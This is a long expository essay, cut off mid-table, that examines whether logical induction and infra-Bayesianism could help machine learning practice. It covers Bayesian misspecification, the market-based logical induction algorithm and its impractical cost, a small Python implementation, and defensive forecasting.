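# Whether logical induction and infra-Bayesianism bear on machine learning practice

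## The two theories and what bearing on practice would mean

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are mathematical theories of how a reasoner should form beliefs when it cannot meet the requirements of ordinary probability theory. Logical induction (2016) concerns a reasoner that lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Infra-Bayesianism (2020) concerns a reasoner whose list of possible worlds leaves out the actual one, and it covers how such a reasoner should act as well as what it should believe. Both grew out of research on the safety of advanced AI. Every machine learning system has limited computing power and an incomplete picture of the world, so either theory might help the people who build these systems, though that depends a good deal on what counts as help.

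### Bayesian learning when the truth is missing

Both theories try to repair Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate accounts of how its data arise, and gives each candidate a weight, its prior probability. When data arrive, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to those data, then rescales so that the weights sum to one again:

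posterior(h) = prior(h) × P(data | h) ÷ [sum of the same product over all candidates]

To predict, it averages the candidates' forecasts using the current weights.

This works very well if the true environment is among the hypotheses that the learner considers, a condition called realizability, or a "grain of truth". If one member of a countable class of hypotheses generates the data, and the learner gives it a nonzero starting weight, however small, the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates this classical result in a chapter on universal prediction.

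A second guarantee does not require that condition. It bounds regret, which is the learner's loss beyond that of a stated benchmark. In prediction the usual loss is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On any data, the Bayesian's total log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis h in its class by at most −log prior(h). This holds because the learner's probability for the data is a sum over the class that includes the term prior(h) × P(data | h), so it is at least as large as that term.

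A Bayesian learner can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis when all its hypotheses are false. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives the example of a learner with two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 80% of the time or that it lands heads 20% of the time, with equal prior weight. The coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4 to the power 10, so the learner favours the 80% hypothesis by about a million to one. More than a third of all runs of 100 fair tosses give a split at least this uneven.

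Longer runs make the problem worse, because the typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 is typical and gives odds of 2^200 to 1. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) studies the same effect in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees and calls it the fair-coin paradox, in which one of two equally wrong models nearly always ends up with a posterior above 0.99 in large datasets. Further tosses can also reverse the surplus and make the learner just as sure of the opposite.

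The regret bound holds throughout. On the 100 tosses above, the learner's log loss is about 123 bits and the better hypothesis's is about 122. A forecaster who said "one half" every time would have had a loss of 100 bits. The learner's regret therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. It is one bit against the best hypothesis in its class but 23 bits against the true probability of one half, and this second figure grows by roughly a third of a bit with every toss.

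Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data. In a review of the subject, Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that collecting more data washes out a poor prior but generally doesn't cure a misspecified model. What happens instead, under regularity conditions, is that the posterior settles near the member of the class closest to the truth, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved for a broad family of models. "Closest" here means smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from forecasting with the model when one could have used the truth. (The two coin hypotheses tie for closest, which is why the learner never settles.)

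The closest wrong model may be good enough. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a learner that assumes every sequence of heads and tails comes from independent tosses of a coin with unknown bias. If heads and tails alternate, its forecast converges to one half, which misses the pattern but is the best forecast available within its class of models. Gelb then considers a sequence in which each run is twice as long as the last, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After the run of 16 heads, the learner has seen 21 heads and 10 tails and puts the chance of another head at two thirds, but the next 32 outcomes are tails. Its forecast keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds forever, and it favours the wrong outcome for longer and longer after the runs switch.

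Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian learning can perform badly even when there is a unique closest model and it is quite good. They simulated a regression problem in which half the data points lay exactly on the correct line, a pattern the standard model can't represent because it assumes constant noise. As data came in, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated curves, and up to about 100 data points the average squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class. In one variant, the learner eventually recovered, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed.

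Gelb argues that the truth is nearly always missing from the hypotheses of a learner at large in the world, because the world takes more computation to describe than the learner can perform, and a learner that is part of the world can't hold an exact model of the whole. A commenter on her essay fairly objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it could never compute. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest clique in a graph (the largest group of points all joined to one another) or the size of the largest group with no joins. Both are very hard to calculate in general, but the learner can tell which one it faces by asking for the value on a graph in which every point is joined to every other. The reply to the comment accepted the example but called it contrived, because a class broad enough to contain the real universe would still be infeasible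 to learn. The reply seems right about general-purpose systems. For a narrow task with well-understood data, realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, may be close enough to true that nobody needs a new theory.

### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Bayesian theory also assumes that the learner can compute what its hypotheses imply. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd and we haven't calculated that digit. Looking at the coin resolves the first uncertainty. The second is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts we already have, and we can reduce it by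 thinking alone.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about statements that logic already settles. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so if φ is true, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't computed the digit would give φ a probability of about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, makes the same point with the 10^100th digit, which nobody can compute in reasonable time, and adds that mathematicians routinely hold degrees of belief about open conjectures.

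Logical induction is an account of what makes probabilities for mathematical statements reasonable. Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published it in September 2016, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They treat a probability as a market price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of one half. A trader is a program that decides each day how much of each sentence to buy or sell, as a continuous function of the prices. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, where polynomial time is the usual formal criterion for efficient computation. The paper proves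 that one exists by constructing an algorithm that prices sentences against a weighted combination of all such traders. It also proves that any prices meeting this criterion have many other properties. Among them, the prices become logically consistent in the limit, they reflect patterns among mathematical truths before those truths are proved, and they settle near 10% for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" if late digits are hard to predict.

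Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, it doesn't select which questions to work on, and its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

### Knightian uncertainty and infra-Bayesianism

An urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and all you know about the mix is that there are at least 30 of each. A ticket pays $1 if the next ball drawn is red. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour values the ticket at 50 cents. Someone else might decline to name a single probability and say only that the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7. This is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, meaning uncertainty to which the reasoner assigns no probabilities.

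The range from 0.3 to 0.7 is a simple credal set, a closed, convex set of admissible probability distributions. A bet's lower expectation is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it. The red ticket and a black ticket each have a lower expectation of 30 cents, although together they are certain to pay $1. The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest lower expectation. Offered the red ticket or 40 cents in cash, a maximin agent takes the cash and the Bayesian takes the ticket. If the urn turns out to be half red, the maximin agent has given up 10 cents on average in exchange for a guarantee that holds for every urn in the range.

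Infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning on this idea. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 26 August 2020. Diffractor is Alexander Appel, according to a later walk-through by adamShimi. The post says that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and that Appel wrote them up and filled out the proofs. They started from the view that statistics has many results for prediction without realizability but very few for reinforcement learning, where the learner's actions affect what it sees next. Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" stands for the set of all distributions over bit sequences with that property, however complicated the other bits are. The agent then picks the policy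 with the best worst-case result over the set, as though an adversary, called Murphy, had chosen the environment. To update such sets consistently, the theory replaces plain probabilities with a-measures, which are scaled measures with a constant offset.

Gelb gives a small example in which the change alters behaviour. There are two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask Bob, who can decline to bet or bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 5 cents a round and bets. But he would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and in the other three quarters Omega can choose a question he would get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set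 includes every way Omega might select the question calculates a negative lower expectation for betting and declines. Gelb acknowledges that Bob could also avoid the loss by dropping his assumption that his answer has no influence on the true one, but she regards that as an odd belief to need. Others may think that a Bayesian should give such beliefs some weight from the start.

### What machine learning practitioners do

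Modern practice looks rather different from this. Engineers pretrain a language model by having a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus. Gradient descent repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the log loss on the current batch. Engineers don't write down a hypothesis class or a prior, and they end up with one setting of the weights rather than a Bayesian's distribution over many. But pretraining is still connected to the coin example. Minimising expected log loss amounts to minimising Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, as Jewson points out for statistical models in general, so the goal of pretraining is the same closest-fitting model that a misspecified Bayesian tends to settle on.

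Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Regret here is the reward lost relative to a benchmark policy, commonly the best one in some stated class. Developers then evaluate the model on held-out tasks, which they have tried to keep out of training. They generally keep a new method if it raises held-out scores for the same computing budget, and give much less weight to a proof that it should.

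### Four ways a theory can bear on practice

Someone could run either theory as an algorithm, use it to change a training objective, turn it into a test for existing systems, or use it to explain what those systems do. Each use requires its own evidence, and a theory that fails at three of them could still be useful for the fourth.

The most direct way to use either theory is to run it. This would take a program that handles a task people care about at least as well as an established method with the same computing budget, and that keeps some stated part of the theory's guarantee. The guarantee is easy to lose. Solomonoff induction, an older ideal that predicts by averaging over every computable hypothesis, can't run on any computer, and Sterkenburg argues that each computable approximation to it gives up universal reliability, the property that made the ideal attractive. Logical induction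 has the advantage that its algorithm is computable as written, but it may need too much computation. A toy implementation shows that the definitions are coherent but is little evidence that the theory is useful. Evidence against this use would be running times that become impractical even on small problems, or a program that performs well only after its programmer has removed whatever set it apart from an ordinary forecaster.

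Changing a training objective requires less from a theory, and neighbouring statistics offers a precedent. Grünwald and van Ommen responded to their regression failure by raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power below one, chosen from the data, so that the learner updates less strongly. In their simulations this did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and almost as well when the model was right. They left open how often real data cause the problem. Comparable evidence for logical induction or infra-Bayesianism would be two training runs with the same network, data and computing budget, in which the run with the changed objective did better on held-out tasks, preferably tasks that differ from the training data in ways the theory is meant to handle. The theory would deserve little credit if the gain disappeared in a comparison with robust training methods that practitioners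 already use, or if the new term turned out to be one of those methods under another name.

A theory can be used to test a system without changing how the system is trained. For example, simple betting programs could trade against the probabilities a language model states for mathematical claims. The criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues can't be used unmodified for this, because it defines exploitation as unlimited winnings over infinitely many days, so no finite record of losses can show that a model violates it. A tester has to choose the bettors, the stakes, the number of questions and the profit that counts as failure, and then argue that the finite test is still relevant to the original criterion. An infra-Bayesian test might check whether an agent's reward ever falls below the minimum that its credal set was supposed to guarantee. Either test would be useful if it predicted problems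 on other tasks and caught faults missed by existing checks, such as calibration (whether claims made with 70% confidence come true about 70% of the time). A test would add nothing if every system failed it or if it only ranked systems by accuracy.

Explanation is the easiest of the four to claim and probably the hardest to establish. Sterkenburg shows why, again using Solomonoff induction. For any computable prediction method, one can choose the technical details so that the method counts as an approximation of the ideal. A description that would fit anything engineers might have built doesn't explain what they did build. So the evidence has to be a prediction, made in advance and preferably numerical, that ordinary Bayesian learning or plain curve-fitting doesn't also make. Finding machinery inside the network that does what the theory describes would strengthen the case considerably. A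 good fit would still leave open whether networks ought to reason that way. Yuan draws the same distinction for human mathematicians. He thinks how they actually use analogy is more a question for cognitive science than for a theory of ideal reasoning. Conversely, if a network departs from the theory, that may only show that the network reasons badly.

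## Running logical induction as its authors wrote it

To run logical induction, a programmer needs exact definitions of the market, the traders and their winnings, and a procedure for setting prices. Garrabrant and colleagues supply all of these, and the procedure is short enough to fit in a small Python package. But setting a single day's prices takes a lot of computation, and no one can conclude much about the prices on a particular day.

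### The exact criterion

A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one a day, with a rational price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. It needs established facts, which a deductive process supplies. A deductive process is a computable procedure that outputs a finite list of sentences, D_n, on each day n and never removes a sentence from the list. In the standard example, D_n lists all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

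A trader produces a strategy for each day, which gives a formula for the number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences. Negative numbers mean sales. The formula can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. It may use addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a restricted form of division, 1 ÷ max(1, x), whose denominator is never less than 1. Every formula built this way is continuous in the prices. The trader must write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

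If a trader buys q shares of a sentence φ at price p, its net worth changes by q × (1 − p) if φ is true and by −q × p if φ is false. Because nobody usually knows yet whether φ is true, the definition values the trader's holdings in every "plausible world". A plausible world assigns true or false to each sentence in a way that makes everything in D_n true and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A sentence that begins "for every x" counts as a single unit, so a plausible world can contain contradictions that only further deduction would expose.

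A trader exploits the market if its net worths, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a trader buys 6 shares of "the sky is blue" for $4.20 and the next day buys 3.5 more for $3.00, at a higher price per share. On the third day the sentence joins the list of established facts.

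| Day | Event | Total paid | Net worth if the sky is blue | Net worth if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 6 shares for $4.20 | $4.20 | +$1.80 | −$4.20 |
| 2 | Buys 3.5 shares for $3.00 | $7.20 | +$2.30 | −$7.20 |
| 3 | "The sky is blue" is established | $7.20 | +$2.30 | No longer plausible |

The trader has made $2.30, but it hasn't exploited the market. To do that, it would have to keep making gains forever while its worst plausible net worth stayed above some fixed floor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader that buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day t, the trader has never had more than 50t cents at risk, and from then on each share it buys earns it a guaranteed 50 cents.

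Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader that buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents pays $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If those prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

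### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one condition, usually by supposing that a market lacks the property and then constructing a polynomial-time trader that would exploit it.

The first is convergence, which means that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents each time. The trader has to limit itself to one share at a time. If it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, it would profit on every cycle, but its risk would grow and its net worth might have no lower bound.

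A second theorem is that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they form a probability distribution. Sentences provable from the axioms have limiting price 1, sentences the axioms refute have limiting price 0, and if two sentences provably can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices.

The calibration theorem concerns a sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down and that the axioms eventually decide. If the nth sentence's price on day n is between 75 and 85 cents for infinitely many n, and the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, then its limit is between 75% and 85%. The formal version gives partial weight to prices near the edges of the range. If the fraction doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often, but it can be far away in between.

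That exception matters when checking calibration on real data. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true or all are false, depending on whether one very late digit of pi is even. A forecaster who can't predict the digit should say 50% every time. But at the end of each block, at least 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value, so the forecaster looks very badly calibrated. They prove a stronger result for cases with prompt feedback. The average error tends to zero on any suitably chosen subsequence where a program can determine each earlier sentence's truth value before the market prices the next one.

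Self-trust means that the market's later prices count as reliable evidence for its current estimates. Very roughly, the market's current estimate for φ is at least 95% on the condition that φ's later price will be above 95 cents, even if φ looks unlikely now.

The most attractive theorem for machine learning may be the one about learning ahead of proof. It applies, for example, to a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, even though the axioms aren't enough to prove this in general. For any particular input n, it can be proved by running the program to the end. As n grows, the price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1, no matter how much later the run would finish. A forecaster that could do this for useful computations would be valuable, but the theorem places no limit on how many early cases the market gets wrong.

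### TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker

The algorithm has three parts. TradingFirm combines a growing list of traders into one, using a routine called Budgeter to cap each trader's losses. MarketMaker then sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

TradingFirm needs a list that includes every polynomial-time trader. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial and enforces the time limit itself. On day n, it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm treats it as making no trades. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list. The first trader is active from day 1, the second from day 2, and so on.

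If TradingFirm just added up all these trades, one trader's losses could offset another's winnings. Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader to a budget of b dollars. Before each trade, it calculates how much of the budget would remain in each plausible world after the trader's earlier trades. It then scales the new trade down so that its loss in any plausible world is no more than the budget remaining in that world. If the trader's unscaled trades had lost b dollars or more in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter stops the trader permanently.

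If the sky trader has a budget of $5, its first purchase could lose $4.20, which leaves 80 cents. Its second purchase could lose $3.00, so Budgeter multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 3.00, and the trader gets about 0.93 shares instead of 3.5. From day 3 it makes no trades, even though the sky turns out to be blue, because its original purchases could have lost $7.20 as of day 2. With a budget of $8, it would make both purchases in full and keep trading.

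Nobody knows in advance how much a good trader has to risk before it starts winning, so TradingFirm combines every trader at every whole-dollar budget into one trader. It gives the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), so it divides the trades of the third trader with a budget of $5 by 256. If a trader exploits the market, its possible losses are bounded, so some budget is large enough never to restrict its trades. All the other entries together can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. The combined trader's winnings are therefore at least the good trader's winnings times its weight, minus $2, so if any trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.

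MarketMaker therefore has to handle only one trader. On day n it receives the combined trader's strategy, a set of formulas that give the number of shares bought or sold at any prices. It then looks for prices at which that trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under every assignment of true and false to the sentences involved. The permitted gains are 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, so they never total more than $1. The combined trader can't exploit these prices, so no trader on the list can.

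Suitable prices exist because trades change continuously with price. In a market with a single sentence, for example, a trader might buy one share at 70 cents or less, sell one share at 90 cents or more, and move smoothly from buying to selling in between. At 80 cents it does nothing, so MarketMaker can set the price there. A second trader might instead jump from buying one share at any price below 80 cents to selling one at 80 cents or above. It would gain more than 20 cents if it buys and the sentence is true, or at least 80 cents if it sells and the sentence is false. MarketMaker therefore has no suitable price from day 3 on, when the permitted gain is at most 12.5 cents.

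With many sentences, the argument needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem. The prices of k sentences form a point in a k-dimensional cube. An adjustment rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is a continuous map from the cube to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At such a point, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is already $1 and sells one only if its price is already $0, so neither trade can make money.

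Continuity also lets the market handle sentences about its own prices. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader whose strategy could jump at 50 cents would buy below that price, sell at or above it, and be right every time. Given a sequence of such sentences, one a day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents and stay so close to it that no polynomial-time trader with continuous strategies can profit from guessing which side the price will fall on.

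Brouwer's theorem shows that good prices exist, but not how to find them. MarketMaker tries finite lists of rational prices one by one until one passes the test. The test is very loose at first. If the smooth trader above were the only trader and had full weight, any price from 50 to about 86 cents would pass on day 1. If the permitted gain were one cent, only prices between about 79.5 and 80.1 cents would pass.

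### What one day costs

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "underspecified", because it depends heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists its traders and MarketMaker lists its rational numbers. This rules out an exact figure, but an example shows the scale. Suppose the combined trader deals in 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries prices in steps of one cent. Each sentence then has 101 possible prices, which gives about 10^40 combinations. There are also 2^20, or about a million, ways to assign true and false to the sentences. Testing every combination against every assignment would take about 10^46 evaluations. At 10^18 evaluations a second, this would take about 30 billion times the age of the universe.

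The search might stop early, but one-cent price steps soon become too coarse. The permitted gain halves each day, so the steps have to shrink roughly in proportion, and each halving for 20 sentences multiplies the number of combinations by about a million. The number of sentences also grows, because new traders add new ones.

Some of this waste is easy to remove. MarketMaker tests every assignment of true and false, including inconsistent ones, and the value of a trade is a sum over sentences. The most favourable assignment for the trader therefore gives each sentence, considered separately, its more profitable truth value. A programmer can find it with 20 small calculations instead of listing the million assignments.

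The price search is harder to fix. For a single sentence, a program can approximate the right price by repeatedly halving an interval. Defensive forecasting, a related family of methods that needs much less computation, depends on this. When there are many sentences and the trades in each depend on the prices of the others, some methods are better than searching a grid, but no known method is fast in every case.

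Budgeter's plausible worlds must be consistent with the established facts and the rules of logic, so it can't treat sentences separately. To find a trader's worst loss, it has to search the truth assignments that satisfy a list of logical constraints, a kind of problem with no known efficient general solution. Budgeter also runs before MarketMaker has set the day's prices, so it outputs a formula in those prices. As written, the formula includes a term for every plausible world. With many sentences, the strategy that reaches MarketMaker may be too long to write down. TradingFirm repeats this process for every active trader and for many budgets.

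The list of traders may be the worst part. Most short programs don't output a valid trading strategy, and most valid strategies are useless. If TradingFirm lists programs in order of length, a trader that takes 100 bits to write, or about 12 characters of text, appears at around position 2^100 and so joins the market on about day 10^30. The proof works for any computable list that includes every trader, so a programmer can move chosen traders to the front, but then the programmer has supplied the knowledge that running the market was supposed to produce.

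The polynomial-time limit in logical induction applies to each trader separately and not to the logical inductor, which has to outdo all of them. No logical inductor for a theory that can describe computations has prices that a program can calculate in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could calculate today's price of the self-referring sentence above before trading. It would then place a fixed order, to buy if the price was below 50 cents and to sell otherwise. A fixed order is continuous because it doesn't respond to prices. The trader would win at least 50 cents every time, and by waiting for each bet to settle before placing the next, it would keep its risk below a dollar or so and exploit the market. Making the inductor faster requires weakening the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues note that restricting them to, say, quadratic time would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster.

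They say they chose their definitions for theoretical clarity, not speed, and the computing requirements above support their verdict that the algorithm is impractical.

### How long the guarantees take

Even with unlimited computing power, a user would want to know how long to wait before trusting the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general answer is computable. Suppose a program took any sentence φ and any margin ε and returned a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε. Then one could decide whether φ is a theorem, which is impossible in general, by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof of φ, and the other for a margin ε and a day after the program's deadline for that margin on which the price of φ is at most 1 − ε.

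If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but the second eventually finds a missed deadline, because another of their results is that a sentence the axioms can't prove has a limiting price strictly below 1. Running both searches would therefore always decide whether φ is a theorem. No procedure can do that for a theory strong enough to represent all computable functions, so the program that supplied the deadlines can't exist.

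This rules out a single computable deadline that covers every sentence. It leaves open computable deadlines for restricted sets of sentences, including most that an engineer would care about. For finitely many sentences and a fixed margin, a deadline exists because it is the latest of finitely many days, although nobody may know which day that is. We can do better by changing MarketMaker slightly, so that it fixes the price of every sentence in D_n at $1 and searches only for the remaining prices, testing them against the worlds that are still plausible. Nobody can profit from an established fact priced at $1, so the original proof still works and the result is still a logical inductor. If we can calculate how long a proof of a sentence will be, as we can for a claim about a particular digit of pi, we can now calculate a day by which the sentence's price is right.

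Such a deadline isn't very useful, since it is just the day the proof arrives. Logical induction was meant to give good prices before then, and the algorithm's finite guarantee for those prices is very weak. The combined trader always gains less than $1, and its gains are at least those of the kth trader with budget b, multiplied by 2^(−k−b), minus $2. So that trader can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If it found a flaw worth 50 cents a day, it could profit from it for over 12 million days before reaching the limit.

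The proof gives only an upper bound, so the actual winnings may be far smaller. By comparison, the Bayesian regret bound guarantees that a Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a prior weight of one in a million has a total log loss at most about 20 bits worse than that hypothesis, on any data of any length. This bound grows with the logarithm of one over the weight, while the market's bound grows with one over the weight itself. The first is in bits and the second in dollars, and the market has to handle logical relations that the Bayesian bound takes for granted. But a practitioner with a finite dataset could use the Bayesian bound and would get almost nothing from the market's.

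### The Python implementation

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small working package that follows the published construction and, according to its description, puts simplicity ahead of efficiency. Its main function, `update`, takes an observation and a trading algorithm from the user and returns a list of sentences with a probability for each. The observation is a sentence that the program treats as true from then on.

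So the package doesn't enumerate traders. Each call adds one hand-written trader to the combination, and the package's enumeration code lists possible worlds rather than programs. This is sensible, because a real enumeration would make even the simplest test impractical. The user also replaces the deductive process by choosing which facts to feed in and when. The package implements only the part of the algorithm that combines the supplied traders under budgets and searches for prices.

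A notebook in the same repository works through an example with three sentences: "Socrates is a man", "Socrates is mortal", and the implication from the first to the second. One step applies the smooth trader described earlier, which switches from buying to selling at 80 cents, to "Socrates is a man". With a permitted gain of one cent, the price search returns exactly 4/5. The search works as the theory describes, but 4/5 is the switching price that the programmer wrote into the trader.

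In the full run, the notebook gives the program the implication, then "Socrates is mortal", then "Socrates is a man", each time with a trader that changes its behaviour when the implication's price reaches 50 cents. After the first update, the implication has a probability of 0, even though the program has just received it as a fact. After the second, it has a probability of 1. "Socrates is a man" has a probability of 0 after all three updates, even though the third supplies it as a fact. "Socrates is mortal" never gets a probability, because the program prices only the sentences that its traders trade or whose prices they use.

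The first of these odd results is compatible with the algorithm. At a price of zero, the trader alone would buy one share of the implication, but its total weight over all budgets is only one half, so the combined trader buys half a share. Its largest possible gain is 50 cents, exactly the limit for day 1. The price of "Socrates is a man" is probably zero for an even simpler reason. None of the supplied traders buys that sentence, although a share bought at that price would be certain to gain a dollar.

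Monastic Academy gives a similar result on the package's page. After one update in its example, "the sky is blue" has a probability of 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has a probability of 0. A trader could sell a share of the first for $1, buy a share of the second for nothing, and be at least $1 ahead in every possible world. Tests of language models for arbitrage check for this kind of inconsistency. The output doesn't show that the code is wrong, though. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any finite number of changes to its early prices, so a short run can't show whether the code meets the criterion.

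The package keeps a much weaker form of the central guarantee. If it follows the construction correctly, and someone could keep calling it forever with enough computing power for each search, none of the traders supplied to it would exploit its prices. The proof requires only a list of traders, which can be written by hand.

The other theorems hold only where the user has supplied the traders that their proofs depend on. To stop a sentence's price from swinging forever between 40 and 60 cents, the user has to include a trader that buys that sentence below 40 and sells it above 60, and a finite list of traders can cover only finitely many sentences and price ranges. Coherence likewise needs traders that bet on each logical relation, and calibration needs traders that look for bias in each sequence of questions. Self-trust is even harder to get, because the package builds its sentences from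 arbitrary labels joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A user can create a label that reads "tomorrow's price will be above 95 cents", but nothing connects it to tomorrow's price unless the user enters the connection as an observation.

Learning ahead of proof would be the most useful property in practice, and it depends on the full enumeration of traders more than any other property does. It holds because the full list includes a trader that bets on whatever pattern the market is missing. With a hand-written list, the market can reflect only the patterns that the user's own traders bet on, so the package becomes a very slow way to combine a few known forecasting rules.

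## Cheaper forecasters built on the same betting principle

A logical inductor must set prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, across many related sentences and for as long as any of them stays undecided. A forecaster that only has to meet a weaker requirement can use the same betting argument and run on a laptop. Such forecasters usually fix a small, structured family of bets in advance, take one question at a time, and learn each answer before the next question arrives.

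### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game about a series of yes-or-no questions. On each round a forecaster announces a probability p, and then the answer y is revealed, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Before the forecaster announces p, a sceptic who bets against the forecasts commits to a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares he will buy at price p (negative if he sells). A share pays $1 if the answer is yes, so the sceptic gains S(p) × (y − p).

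They prove that the forecaster can stop the sceptic from ever making money, on any round, whatever the answers turn out to be. The rule has three cases:

- If S(p) is zero at some p, forecast that p. The sceptic then makes no bet.
- If S(p) is positive everywhere, forecast 1. The sceptic pays $1 for shares that can't be worth more than $1.
- If S(p) is negative everywhere, forecast 0. The sceptic gives shares away.

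A continuous function that never reaches zero is either always positive or always negative, so there are no other cases. This is MarketMaker's problem for a single logical sentence, so the forecaster can find the price by repeatedly halving an interval.

How good the forecasts are then depends on which sceptic the forecaster defends against. Suppose the sceptic only checks whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Perdomo and Recht (2025) show in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that the rule then repeats the last outcome with complete confidence. If it rained today, it gives a 100% chance of rain tomorrow. These forecasts are silly, but over T days their average comes within 1/T of the average outcome, which is about as good as anyone can do on this test.

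A better sceptic looks for errors among similar forecasts. Vovk and his co-authors let him bet

S(p) = sum over past rounds i of K(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where K, called a kernel, is close to 1 when p is near the old forecast pᵢ and close to 0 when it is far away. The sceptic therefore buys at prices where past forecasts have been too low and sells where they have been too high.

This example uses the kernel exp(−(p − q)²/0.1), with past forecasts of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 and outcomes of 1, 1 and 0. The errors are +0.6, +0.4 and −1. Each column below gives one past round's contribution to S(p).

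| Candidate p | From the forecast of 0.4 | From the forecast of 0.6 | From the forecast of 1 | S(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.36 | −0.08 | +0.82 |
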